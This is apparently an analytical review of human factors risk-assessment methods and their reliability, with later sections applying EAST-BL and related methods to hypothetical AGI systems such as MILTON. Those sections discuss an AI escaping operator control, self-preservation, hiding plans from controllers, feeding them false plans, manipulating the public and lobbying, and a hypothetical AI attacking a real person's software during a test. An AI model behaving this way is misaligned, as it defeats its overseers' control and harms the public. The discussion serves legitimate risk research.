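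Stanton and Baber describe a similar test in *Error by design*. Three groups of 36 students predicted the errors people would make when buying a 24p chocolate bar with a 50p coin. One group had only general teaching about human error, one learned SHERPA, and one learned TAFEI, in which the analyst maps a user's actions onto the states of the machine and looks for actions that could lead to the wrong state. The researchers compared the predictions with nine types of error seen in 75 real purchases. Both trained groups caught more errors than the untrained one. SHERPA users had the most hits but also more false alarms than TAFEI users, which Stanton and Baber attribute to novices preferring to predict too many errors rather than miss some.

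Unlike the first group, the trained groups also had an extra hour of instruction and a ready-made HTA of the purchase. The test therefore shows that the package helps, but not how much of the benefit comes from SHERPA's list of error types. When 25 students repeated a SHERPA analysis on three occasions, their reliability was moderate.

Experts may do better, though there is little evidence. Two experts in the methods predicted errors at London Underground ticket machines. In one later account, Baber and Stanton say that SHERPA predicted 12 of the 15 error types (80%), but in another, Stanton and Baber add that only nine of those 12 were observed.

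The pilot study used a more demanding task, landing a modern airliner with the autoland system. Its 37 participants were undergraduates with no experience of flying or predicting errors. Each used one of four methods: SHERPA, a version of the chemical industry's HAZOP guidewords, a set of prompting questions called HEIST, or the Human Error Template (HET), a list of 12 error types that the team had developed for flight decks. They worked from an HTA, photographs of the controls and a demonstration on a flight simulator, and repeated the analysis four weeks later. The team judged their predictions against a survey of 46 pilots, who reported 57 types of error that they had made or seen a colleague make.

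HET users had the best average sensitivity of the four groups, at 0.66 and then 0.65. They predicted nearly nine in ten of the errors pilots reported, but the scores imply a false alarm rate of about 0.56, so they also predicted more than half of the errors that no pilot reported. As Stanton and colleagues acknowledge, HET also had a considerable advantage because the team had developed it partly from a review of aviation incidents, while the other three methods came from nuclear power and process plants.

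Pooling the predictions of six people from each group raised sensitivity to 0.69 on both occasions. That was significantly better than SHERPA or HEIST, but not better than HET alone. It is unclear how the predictions were pooled. On the second occasion, the pool's scores imply a hit rate of about 0.72, against 0.89 for the average HET user. If the pool had kept every prediction and been scored against the same errors, its hit rate could not have been lower than its members'.

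### Tests of methods for whole systems

Nobody can stand beside an air force or a hospital and tick off its errors as they happen, so the methods for whole systems are harder to test. Researchers have compared EAST-BL with three rivals:

- **STPA** (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis): the analyst maps who controls what, and asks how each control action could be unsafe if it were missing, wrong, mistimed or of the wrong duration.
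- **Net-HARMS** (Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System): the analyst asks how each task in a network could go wrong, and then what new risks arise when those failures interact.
- **FRAM** (Functional Resonance Analysis Method): the analyst describes the system's functions and traces how ordinary variation in one affects the others.

Hulme, McLean and colleagues (2021), in *Systems thinking-based risk assessment methods applied to sports performance*, applied the first two and EAST-BL to an elite women's road cycling team to identify risks to the team's performance. The number and types of risk they found differed between methods. This is useful for someone choosing a method, but a longer list of risks isn't necessarily more accurate.

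Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022) report the main test of accuracy in *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods in Human Factors*. They checked whether analysts using STPA, EAST-BL and Net-HARMS repeated their own results, and whether those results matched an outside standard. Reliability and validity were weak to moderate for all three methods, where this group's work uses "weak" for a correlation of about 0.2 and "moderate" for about 0.5. Analysts identified the most risks with STPA, but the differences in score between the methods were not statistically significant.

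McCormack, Read and colleagues (2023) found a clearer ranking in *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*. They compared all four methods on an imaginary workplace, and STPA had the highest hit rate, the second-lowest false alarm rate and the highest MCC. But a different analyst applied each method, so STPA may have done well only because its analyst was the most skilled.

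### When the same analyst does the work twice

*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) examines methods for explaining past accidents, not predicting risks, but it gives the fullest picture of how much analysts vary. Thirty safety and human factors professionals analysed the Uber collision in Arizona twice, four weeks apart, using three methods each time. With AcciMap, they placed causes at levels up to government and drew links between them. With STAMP-CAST, a relative of STPA, they assigned causes to failures of control or feedback. With AcciNet, they assigned causes to a network of tasks like the one in EAST.

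The researchers treated the first analysis as a prediction of the second, so they counted a judgement as a hit if the analyst made it both times. They also compared ten of the more experienced participants with each other.

| Method | Hit rate, same analyst | Hit rate, different analysts | MCC, same analyst | MCC, different analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AcciMap | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| STAMP-CAST | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
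| AcciNet | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.34 |

The same person therefore repeated only a little over half of their own judgements after a month. The researchers' threshold for an acceptable hit rate was 0.8. STAMP-CAST users seem to have agreed with each other as much as with their own earlier judgements, but the columns cover different people. The comparison between analysts used only the ten experienced analysts, after their second round of training.

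Drawing links between causes was the least consistent part of the analysis. Analysts using AcciMap put 76% of the causes at the same level on both occasions, but repeated only 36% of the links. Different analysts had about 27% of their links in common. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* also cites work by Igene, Johnson and Long in which three teams applied AcciMap to the same healthcare incident and drew 15, 31 and 21 links. This is worrying for EAST too, since its models consist largely of links.

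Results probably vary more in real investigations, because analysts normally have to produce the list of causes, the control structure and the task network themselves. Here the organisers supplied all three. The low false alarm rates, all under 0.1, are due in good part to the padding problem described above, because each cause had many places where it plainly didn't belong.

On the other hand, the participants were still learning. The paper's abstract calls them expert analysts, but before the training only eight of the 30 rated their expertise as medium or high in AcciMap, two in STAMP-CAST and none in AcciNet. The training covered all three methods in six hours. People who use one method every week might well be more consistent, and the researchers call for a test with highly trained analysts.

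### Whether the benchmark is right

In *Error by design*, Stanton and Baber criticised usability researchers who checked predictions against other predictions, such as an expert's list of problems drawn up with the same technique. They found this "somewhat odd" and observed real users instead. Later tests of whole-system methods come close to the practice Stanton and Baber criticised. In *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2021) scored AcciMap, STAMP-CAST and AcciNet against an expert analysis and judged the validity of all three unsatisfactory, although an analyst who disagrees with an expert may have seen something the expert missed.

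In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat, Salmon and Goode compared the risks participants identified using Net-HARMS with a benchmark that two of the three had written and subject matter experts had reviewed. Individual participants scored poorly. However, when an expert looked through their false alarms, some appeared to be credible risks. If so, the benchmark was incomplete and the scores understate how well the participants did.

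Observed errors are a better standard, but rare errors may not occur during the observations. Stanton and Baber defend their sample of 75 purchases by citing earlier observations of more than 300 transactions, in which no new types of error appeared after the first 75. That is convincing for a chocolate machine, but it would be much less so for an error that happens once in 100,000 landings. Such an error would almost certainly not occur in the sample, so a correct prediction of it would count as a false alarm.

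Another concern is that researchers often test methods they helped to create. HET came out best in its developers' own study, and Salmon helped to develop Net-HARMS as well as test it. But any bias has not been consistent. Nancy Leveson, an engineer outside the group, developed STAMP-CAST and STPA, which came out best in two of the comparisons above.

Some critics doubt that such scores mean much. Heimrich Kanis has argued that ergonomists use "validity" so loosely that the word means little, and that they often reduce validation to checking that a finding holds. He also criticised how they report reliability and validity, and proposed a framework for improving this reporting. In *Commentary on the paper by Heimrich Kanis*, Stanton (2014) largely agreed, but also wanted a standard format for reporting methods that would cover their usefulness as well.

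Stanton and his collaborators disagree about whether every method needs evidence that its results are repeatable and correct. In *Methodological issues in systems Human Factors and Ergonomics*, by Salmon, Read and colleagues, each co-author answers the same questions separately. Gemma Read follows Annett in distinguishing methods that measure something, such as fatigue, from methods that help an analyst understand a complex system, and thinks it may be wrong to hold both to the same standard. Asked whether all methods need such evidence, Stanton replies, "It concerns me that this question even has to be asked". He accepts, though, that high reliability may be undesirable when people use a method creatively, because it could narrow the range of ideas.

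Read's distinction is reasonable for a diagram that helps a team to talk. It is less useful for EAST-BL or STPA, which produce a list of risks that somebody will spend money on. That person would want to know if half the list would have been different had the analysis been done a month later.

### Whether to pool several analysts

If individual analysts are unreliable, their analyses can be combined. Dallat and colleagues found that pooling participants' analyses significantly improved validity, and concluded that Net-HARMS reaches high validity when analysts work this way. *Validating the strategies analysis diagram* (2014) tested a method for setting out the different ways people might do a task, and had a similar result with novices.

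Salmon goes further in the 2020 exchange, saying that a front-line worker, a manager and a regulator produce entirely different analyses because each knows a different part of the system, and that combining them gives a much fuller picture. On this view, low agreement between analysts is a sign that the team was well chosen. Yet *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, a study Salmon helped to run, warns that pooling unreliable analyses adds false alarms as well as hits.

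Some arithmetic helps here. Suppose several analysts each perform like the one in the invented case, finding 30 of the 50 real errors and raising 20 false alarms from the other 150, and suppose their successes and mistakes are independent. The approximate results are:

| Pool | Hits (of 50) | False alarms (of 150) | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One analyst | 30 | 20 | 0.47 |
| Two analysts, keeping everything | 42 | 37 | 0.53 |
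| Five analysts, keeping everything | 49 | 77 | 0.42 |
| Three analysts, keeping what at least two found | 32 | 7 | 0.65 |

A second analyst helps, but a team of five that keeps every risk its members identify scores lower on the MCC than one person, although it misses almost nothing. Voting gives the best score, but it discards the risks that only the front-line worker could see, which Salmon wants to keep. In a safety-critical system, missing a risk may do far more harm than spending an hour dismissing a false one, and the MCC does not reflect that difference.

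Salmon's argument also explains only part of the disagreement. A manager and a train driver may differ because they know different things, but that can't explain why one person gives different answers in October and November. At least some of the variation is noise, and a sensible way of pooling answers has to remove it without losing rare insights.

### What a practitioner can do

The nature of the problem and the time available are better reasons than accuracy for choosing among EAST-BL, STPA and Net-HARMS. STPA has a slight advantage in accuracy, but the only evidence for it is one unreplicated ranking and a longer list of risks. Whichever method they use, practitioners should treat one person's analysis as a draft.

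At least two people, preferably with different jobs in the system, should do the analysis separately and then compare results. *Validating the strategies analysis diagram* recommends building individual models first and an agreed group model afterwards. Risks that more than one person found can go straight onto the list. Someone who knows the work should then examine each risk that only one person found, and record why it was kept or dropped. This takes longer than voting, but it doesn't discard a risk just because only one person noticed it.

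If there is no money for two full analyses, a second analyst can redo a sample. In a model the size of the Hawk's, with 31 links, the second analyst might break eight or ten of them without seeing the first analyst's table. If the two lists share only half their risks, the remaining links need a second analyst too. A better check for a ticket machine or a car radio is to build a prototype, watch several dozen people use it and record which of the predicted errors they make.

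## Applying the methods to artificial general intelligence

A group at the University of the Sunshine Coast (UniSC) in Australia, led by Paul Salmon and Scott McLean, has used EAST broken links (EAST-BL) and a related method to predict the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as an AI able to do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. Watching people use a machine is a good way to check such predictions, but nobody can do that for AGI because it does not exist yet. Stanton co-authored most of the papers on this work but is not the first author of any.

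### The case for human factors methods

In *Putting the humanity into inhuman systems*, a paper Stanton did not co-write, Salmon, Carden and Hancock (2021) used a thought experiment to consider what each of 15 categories of human factors method could contribute to designing an AI like Prometheus. Prometheus is a fictional AI in Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* whose makers use it to gain wealth and then political power. Salmon and colleagues concluded that all 15 categories could help, although some methods needed extending. Because no category failed, the exercise is closer to a research agenda than a test.

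*The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (McLean, Read and colleagues, 2021), on which Stanton was fifth of six authors, reviewed the published research and found only 16 eligible articles. Eight were philosophical discussions, five used modelling, two assessed existing standards or laws, and one was a survey. Only three of the 16 described what the AGI would do. The reviewers considered this a serious gap because most risk assessment methods need at least a description of a system's tasks and goals.

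The review found little formal modelling partly because it excluded books, preprints and conference papers, although it acknowledged that computer scientists routinely publish new research at conferences. Its result shows only that formal modelling was scarce in journals, not that AI safety researchers had neglected it.

For *Managing the risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), Salmon put three questions to nine other researchers, including Stanton, and also answered them himself. He argued that the strength of human factors is modelling complex systems and forecasting the risks that emerge from them, with methods such as EAST-BL and STPA. Stanton expected AGI to bring all the known risks of automation, "only more so", and recommended using EAST and cognitive work analysis before AGI is introduced. Nancy Cooke doubted that AGI is possible, and McLean warned that most of the methods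 are slow to apply and give a static picture, while an AGI might learn and change quickly.

The general argument is reasonable, because the harm an AI does depends partly on who supervises it, what they know and what they can stop, and analysts built these methods to study such questions. It is harder to establish whether analysts can also use them to find what is new about AGI.

### Inventing MILTON and breaking its links

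*Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems* (McLean, King and colleagues, 2023) tests EAST-BL on an imaginary AGI called MILTON, which manages the roads of one Australian state around 2050. Its government owners want roads that are safe, efficient, and environmentally and economically sustainable. MILTON controls autonomous vehicles, electronic signs and surveillance systems, among other things, but people still drive some of the cars. A team of technicians, programmers and computer scientists monitors MILTON.

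The researchers worked in five stages:

1. In three online workshops, they invented the system. They agreed its goals, then the people, machines and infrastructure it would need, drawing on an existing model of how Australia controls its road transport.
2. Six of the eight authors met for two days and built the task, social and information networks. Stanton and Chris Baber reviewed the drafts afterwards and suggested changes.
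3. Four analysts listed the information that should pass along each link, and the other authors reviewed the lists.
4. McLean broke the links one at a time and wrote down what would follow. Salmon checked the results, and then the rest of the team did.
5. Brandon King coded each risk by the goal it threatened, adding codes for risks that fitted none of the goals. McLean checked the coding.

The finished model has five main tasks, 33 agents and 41 items of information. The items include ordinary data about traffic and crashes, but also "AGI plans" and "imagination", meaning MILTON's simulations of possible courses of action. These entries condense some of the published ones:

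| Link | Information lost | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Road system operations → AGI system operations | Crash and injury data | MILTON does not respond to new dangers |
| MILTON → drivers of semi-autonomous vehicles | Road conditions | Drivers plan unsafe trips |
| Road system operations → managing public relations | Financial data | The public distrusts MILTON |
| AGI system management → AGI system operations | MILTON's objectives | MILTON pursues its own goals and may escape its operators' control |
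| MILTON → its controllers | AGI plans | Controllers do not know what MILTON intends and cannot keep control |

McLean and colleagues found 363 risks, 141 from links between tasks and 222 from links between agents. A risk can have several codes, so the totals below add up to 488.

| Code | Between tasks | Between agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 65 | 118 | 183 |
| Efficiency | 51 | 81 | 132 |
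| Public relations | 38 | 35 | 73 |
| Design | none reported | 26 | 26 |
| Environment | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| Escape from human control | 11 | 10 | 21 |
| Economy | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Compliance | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Self-preservation | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These counts are a poor guide to importance, because they depend on how finely the team divided up the information and nobody rated the risks for likelihood or severity. Escape from human control accounts for about 6% of the list, but one such event could be worse than all the traffic jams combined. The published entries also lack mitigations, which Stanton and Harvey included in their Hawk analysis. McLean and colleagues instead give general advice, such as using complete training data and maintaining human oversight, and leave specific controls to later research.

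The public relations risks are the most distinctive result, because a general discussion of superintelligence could easily miss such a practical problem. If MILTON does not explain how well it is doing, people may distrust it and the government may withdraw it.

### A mismatch in the number of links

McLean and colleagues state that their social network contains only two-way links between MILTON and other agents. With 32 other agents, that allows at most 64 links (32 × 2), yet they report 546. Their reported density of 0.51 roughly matches 546 of the 1,056 links (33 × 32) possible when any agent can communicate with any other.

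The scores for individual agents also fit the larger network. They imply that MILTON has 19 outgoing and 12 incoming links. Personal apps, the police and social media all score higher than MILTON on every measure, which could not happen if every link connected to MILTON.

McLean and colleagues most likely built a full network, calculated the scores from it, and then broke only MILTON's links. They don't say so in the paper, but all the risks between agents that they print involve MILTON. The 222 risks average about seven for each of the 31 links, similar to the eight that Stanton and Harvey found when they broke the link between the Hawk's duty holder and its pilot. If this is right, McLean and colleagues left more than 500 links unbroken, such as those between police and drivers. They list leaving out links without MILTON as a limitation and say that they present only a subset of the potential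 risks, but they call the analysis comprehensive in their conclusion.

### The combat aircraft studies

The same eight researchers also imagined an uncrewed combat aircraft run by an AGI. They analysed it with Work Domain Analysis-Broken Nodes in a conference paper, *It’s risk, Jim, but not as we know it* (Salmon, McLean and colleagues, 2022). They added EAST-BL in a longer article, *When tomorrow comes* (Salmon, McLean and colleagues, 2024).

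Work Domain Analysis is the first stage of cognitive work analysis. The analyst draws a hierarchy with the system's purposes at the top, followed by the values and priorities people use to judge its performance, then its functions, and finally the physical processes and objects it uses. Each box, or node, is linked to boxes above it, which show why it is there, and to boxes below it, which show how the system achieves it. For the community centre's tea, the purpose is that visitors have a drink, the values include a short queue and no injuries, one function is heating water, and one object is the kettle.

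Breaking a node means supposing that it fails and tracing the effects through the hierarchy. Without the kettle, the centre has to use the urn or stop serving tea. If the value "no injuries" fails while everything else works, the centre serves tea very quickly but scalds people. An EAST network has no separate place for values, so an analyst using it has less reason to consider what happens when one fails.

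That difference may help explain the 2022 result. Salmon and colleagues concluded that the most critical risks arose when the AGI pursued its goals at the expense of other values or became too intelligent for people to manage, rather than from poor performance.

The 2024 article groups the risks into five categories: sub-optimal performance, goal alignment, superintelligence, over-control and enfeeblement. Goal alignment concerns whether the AGI's goals match what people want, and enfeeblement usually means that people lose abilities by relying on machines. Salmon and colleagues argue that existing defence design processes can manage most of the performance risks, but that conventional safety management has never had to deal with goal alignment or superintelligence. A safety manager can use this distinction to identify which risks need new controls.

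They call for three kinds of control. The examples of the second and third come from UniSC's *Managing the risks posed by Artificial General Intelligence*, a description of the research project:

| Where the control acts | What it includes |
|---|---|
| On developers | Measures to ensure that they create safe systems |
| Inside the AGI | Common sense, morals, decision rules, operating procedures |
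| In the wider system | Regulation, codes of practice, monitoring, maintenance, infrastructure |

UniSC lists these three kinds of controls as the starting point of a three-year project to design and test each kind, and the newest publication it cites is from 2020, so the aircraft study did not discover them. In 2024 the group was still calling for work to develop the controls.

Lawmakers have meanwhile started to place obligations on AI developers. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, name three such measures that deal with loss of control over AI: California's Senate Bill 53, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and a proposed US law called the AI Risk Evaluation Act.

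### The limits of an invented system

The Hawk model came from an expert on a real training programme, whereas MILTON's inventors supplied everything themselves and then reviewed their own results. McLean and colleagues accept that nobody outside the team validated their model, and explain that no experts on such a system exist.

The MILTON analysis makes the worry about escape more specific by showing who would need to know what, but it is not independent evidence that the worry is correct. The 2021 review had already listed "AGI removing itself from the control of human owners/managers" as its first category of risk, and all six of its authors later worked on MILTON. The team gave MILTON items of information such as "AGI behaviour" and "threats from AGI", and breaking links that carried this kind of information led back to escape. Even the public relations risks partly result from the team's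 decision to make public relations one of MILTON's five tasks.

The imagined date of 2050 now looks late as well. The team chose it to fit estimates, based on expert surveys published in 2011 and 2016, that AGI would arrive between 2040 and 2070. Many forecasts are now much earlier. Tony Carden, who helped invent MILTON, had already noted in *Managing the risks of Artificial General Intelligence* that estimates were getting shorter.

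The earlier dates may also prove wrong. But Stanton argued in 2023 that human factors could help most because AGI was probably some way off. If there is much less time, McLean's complaint that the methods are slow becomes more serious.

### When the AI is well informed and has the wrong goal

Breaking links works well for studying failures in which MILTON does not receive information it needs, such as a report of an icy bridge. It is much less suited to studying an AI that has all the information it needs but pursues a goal its owners would reject.

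McLean and colleagues give an example of this. They suggest that MILTON might run a social media campaign to get human drivers off the road, lobby governments, or influence insurers to raise premiums. All these schemes depend on links that work. The team came up with the schemes after drawing the network and inferring from its scores that MILTON could use apps and social media to reach people with whom it had no direct link. Breaking links did not help them find these schemes.

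The escape entries have a related problem. If MILTON's plans do not reach its controllers, a cable may have failed or MILTON may be hiding the plans. McLean and colleagues mention both possibilities, but the method treats them alike, even though a second cable would help only if the first had failed.

Suppose an AI model, during a cybersecurity test, attacks a software project that belongs to a real person outside the test. An analyst using the broken-links method might list "the target is a real person" as information the model needed, assume the model did not receive it, and recommend telling the model.

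That remedy should work if the model attacked only because it mistook the target for a simulation. But if the model would attack just as often after being told the target is real, a missing fact cannot be the whole explanation. The analyst then has to ask what the model is trying to achieve, which the broken-links procedure does not prompt them to do.

Defenders of the method can reasonably reply that an EAST model also includes the people who should notice and intervene. An analyst would ask who learns that a test has reached a real system, how soon, and who has the authority to stop it. Those questions matter whatever the AI's motives are. They apply to several of MILTON's escape risks, which involve plans, behaviour or explanations that never reach its controllers.

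But the reply assumes that the controllers receive true information. An AI can send them a false plan without breaking any link, and Stanton had already listed wrong information among the matters that needed more work. Work Domain Analysis makes an analyst more likely to consider a neglected value. Neither method can show whether a particular AI would neglect it, so someone has to test the AI to find out.

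### Other borrowed methods and their uptake

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviewed ten techniques from other industries, including finance, aviation and nuclear power, that companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could use to assess catastrophic risks. Koessler and Schuett also concluded that such techniques were helpful but "by no means sufficient", and wanted companies to test their models for dangerous capabilities and propensities as well.

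Koessler and Schuett's ten techniques include STPA but not EAST-BL. They only "encouraged" STPA, while they "strongly recommended" risk matrices and the Delphi technique, a procedure for collecting and combining experts' judgements. Both would fill gaps in the MILTON study, since a matrix would rank the 363 risks and a Delphi exercise would bring in opinions from outside the team. Koessler and Schuett left out techniques meant to make people reliable at routine tasks, but thought these might become more relevant later.

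In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) start much as an EAST analyst does, by finding each point where a person and an AI exchange information. They then consider more ways for the exchange to fail. The AI's output might be inaccurate, biased or unstable, and the person might ignore it or trust it too much. In their invented example, an AI recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers, but the order keeps changing or takes too long to understand. An analyst could add checks for these failures to EAST-BL fairly easily, but the checks would not reveal an AI's goals, which Larwood and colleagues recognise can conflict with an operator's intent.

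Other researchers have taken some notice of the Australian group's work. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *The Risks Associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) summarises the 2021 review as one of the risk frameworks in its collection. *The Moral Compass as a Design Constraint*, a preprint, also applies cognitive work analysis to the design of safe AGI. But Salmon and his co-authors wrote in 2023 that there was little evidence of human factors influencing AGI development programmes, and there is still no public sign that an AI company has used EAST-BL. A company that tried it could at least base its model on real staff, real software and records of past incidents, none of which MILTON's inventors had.
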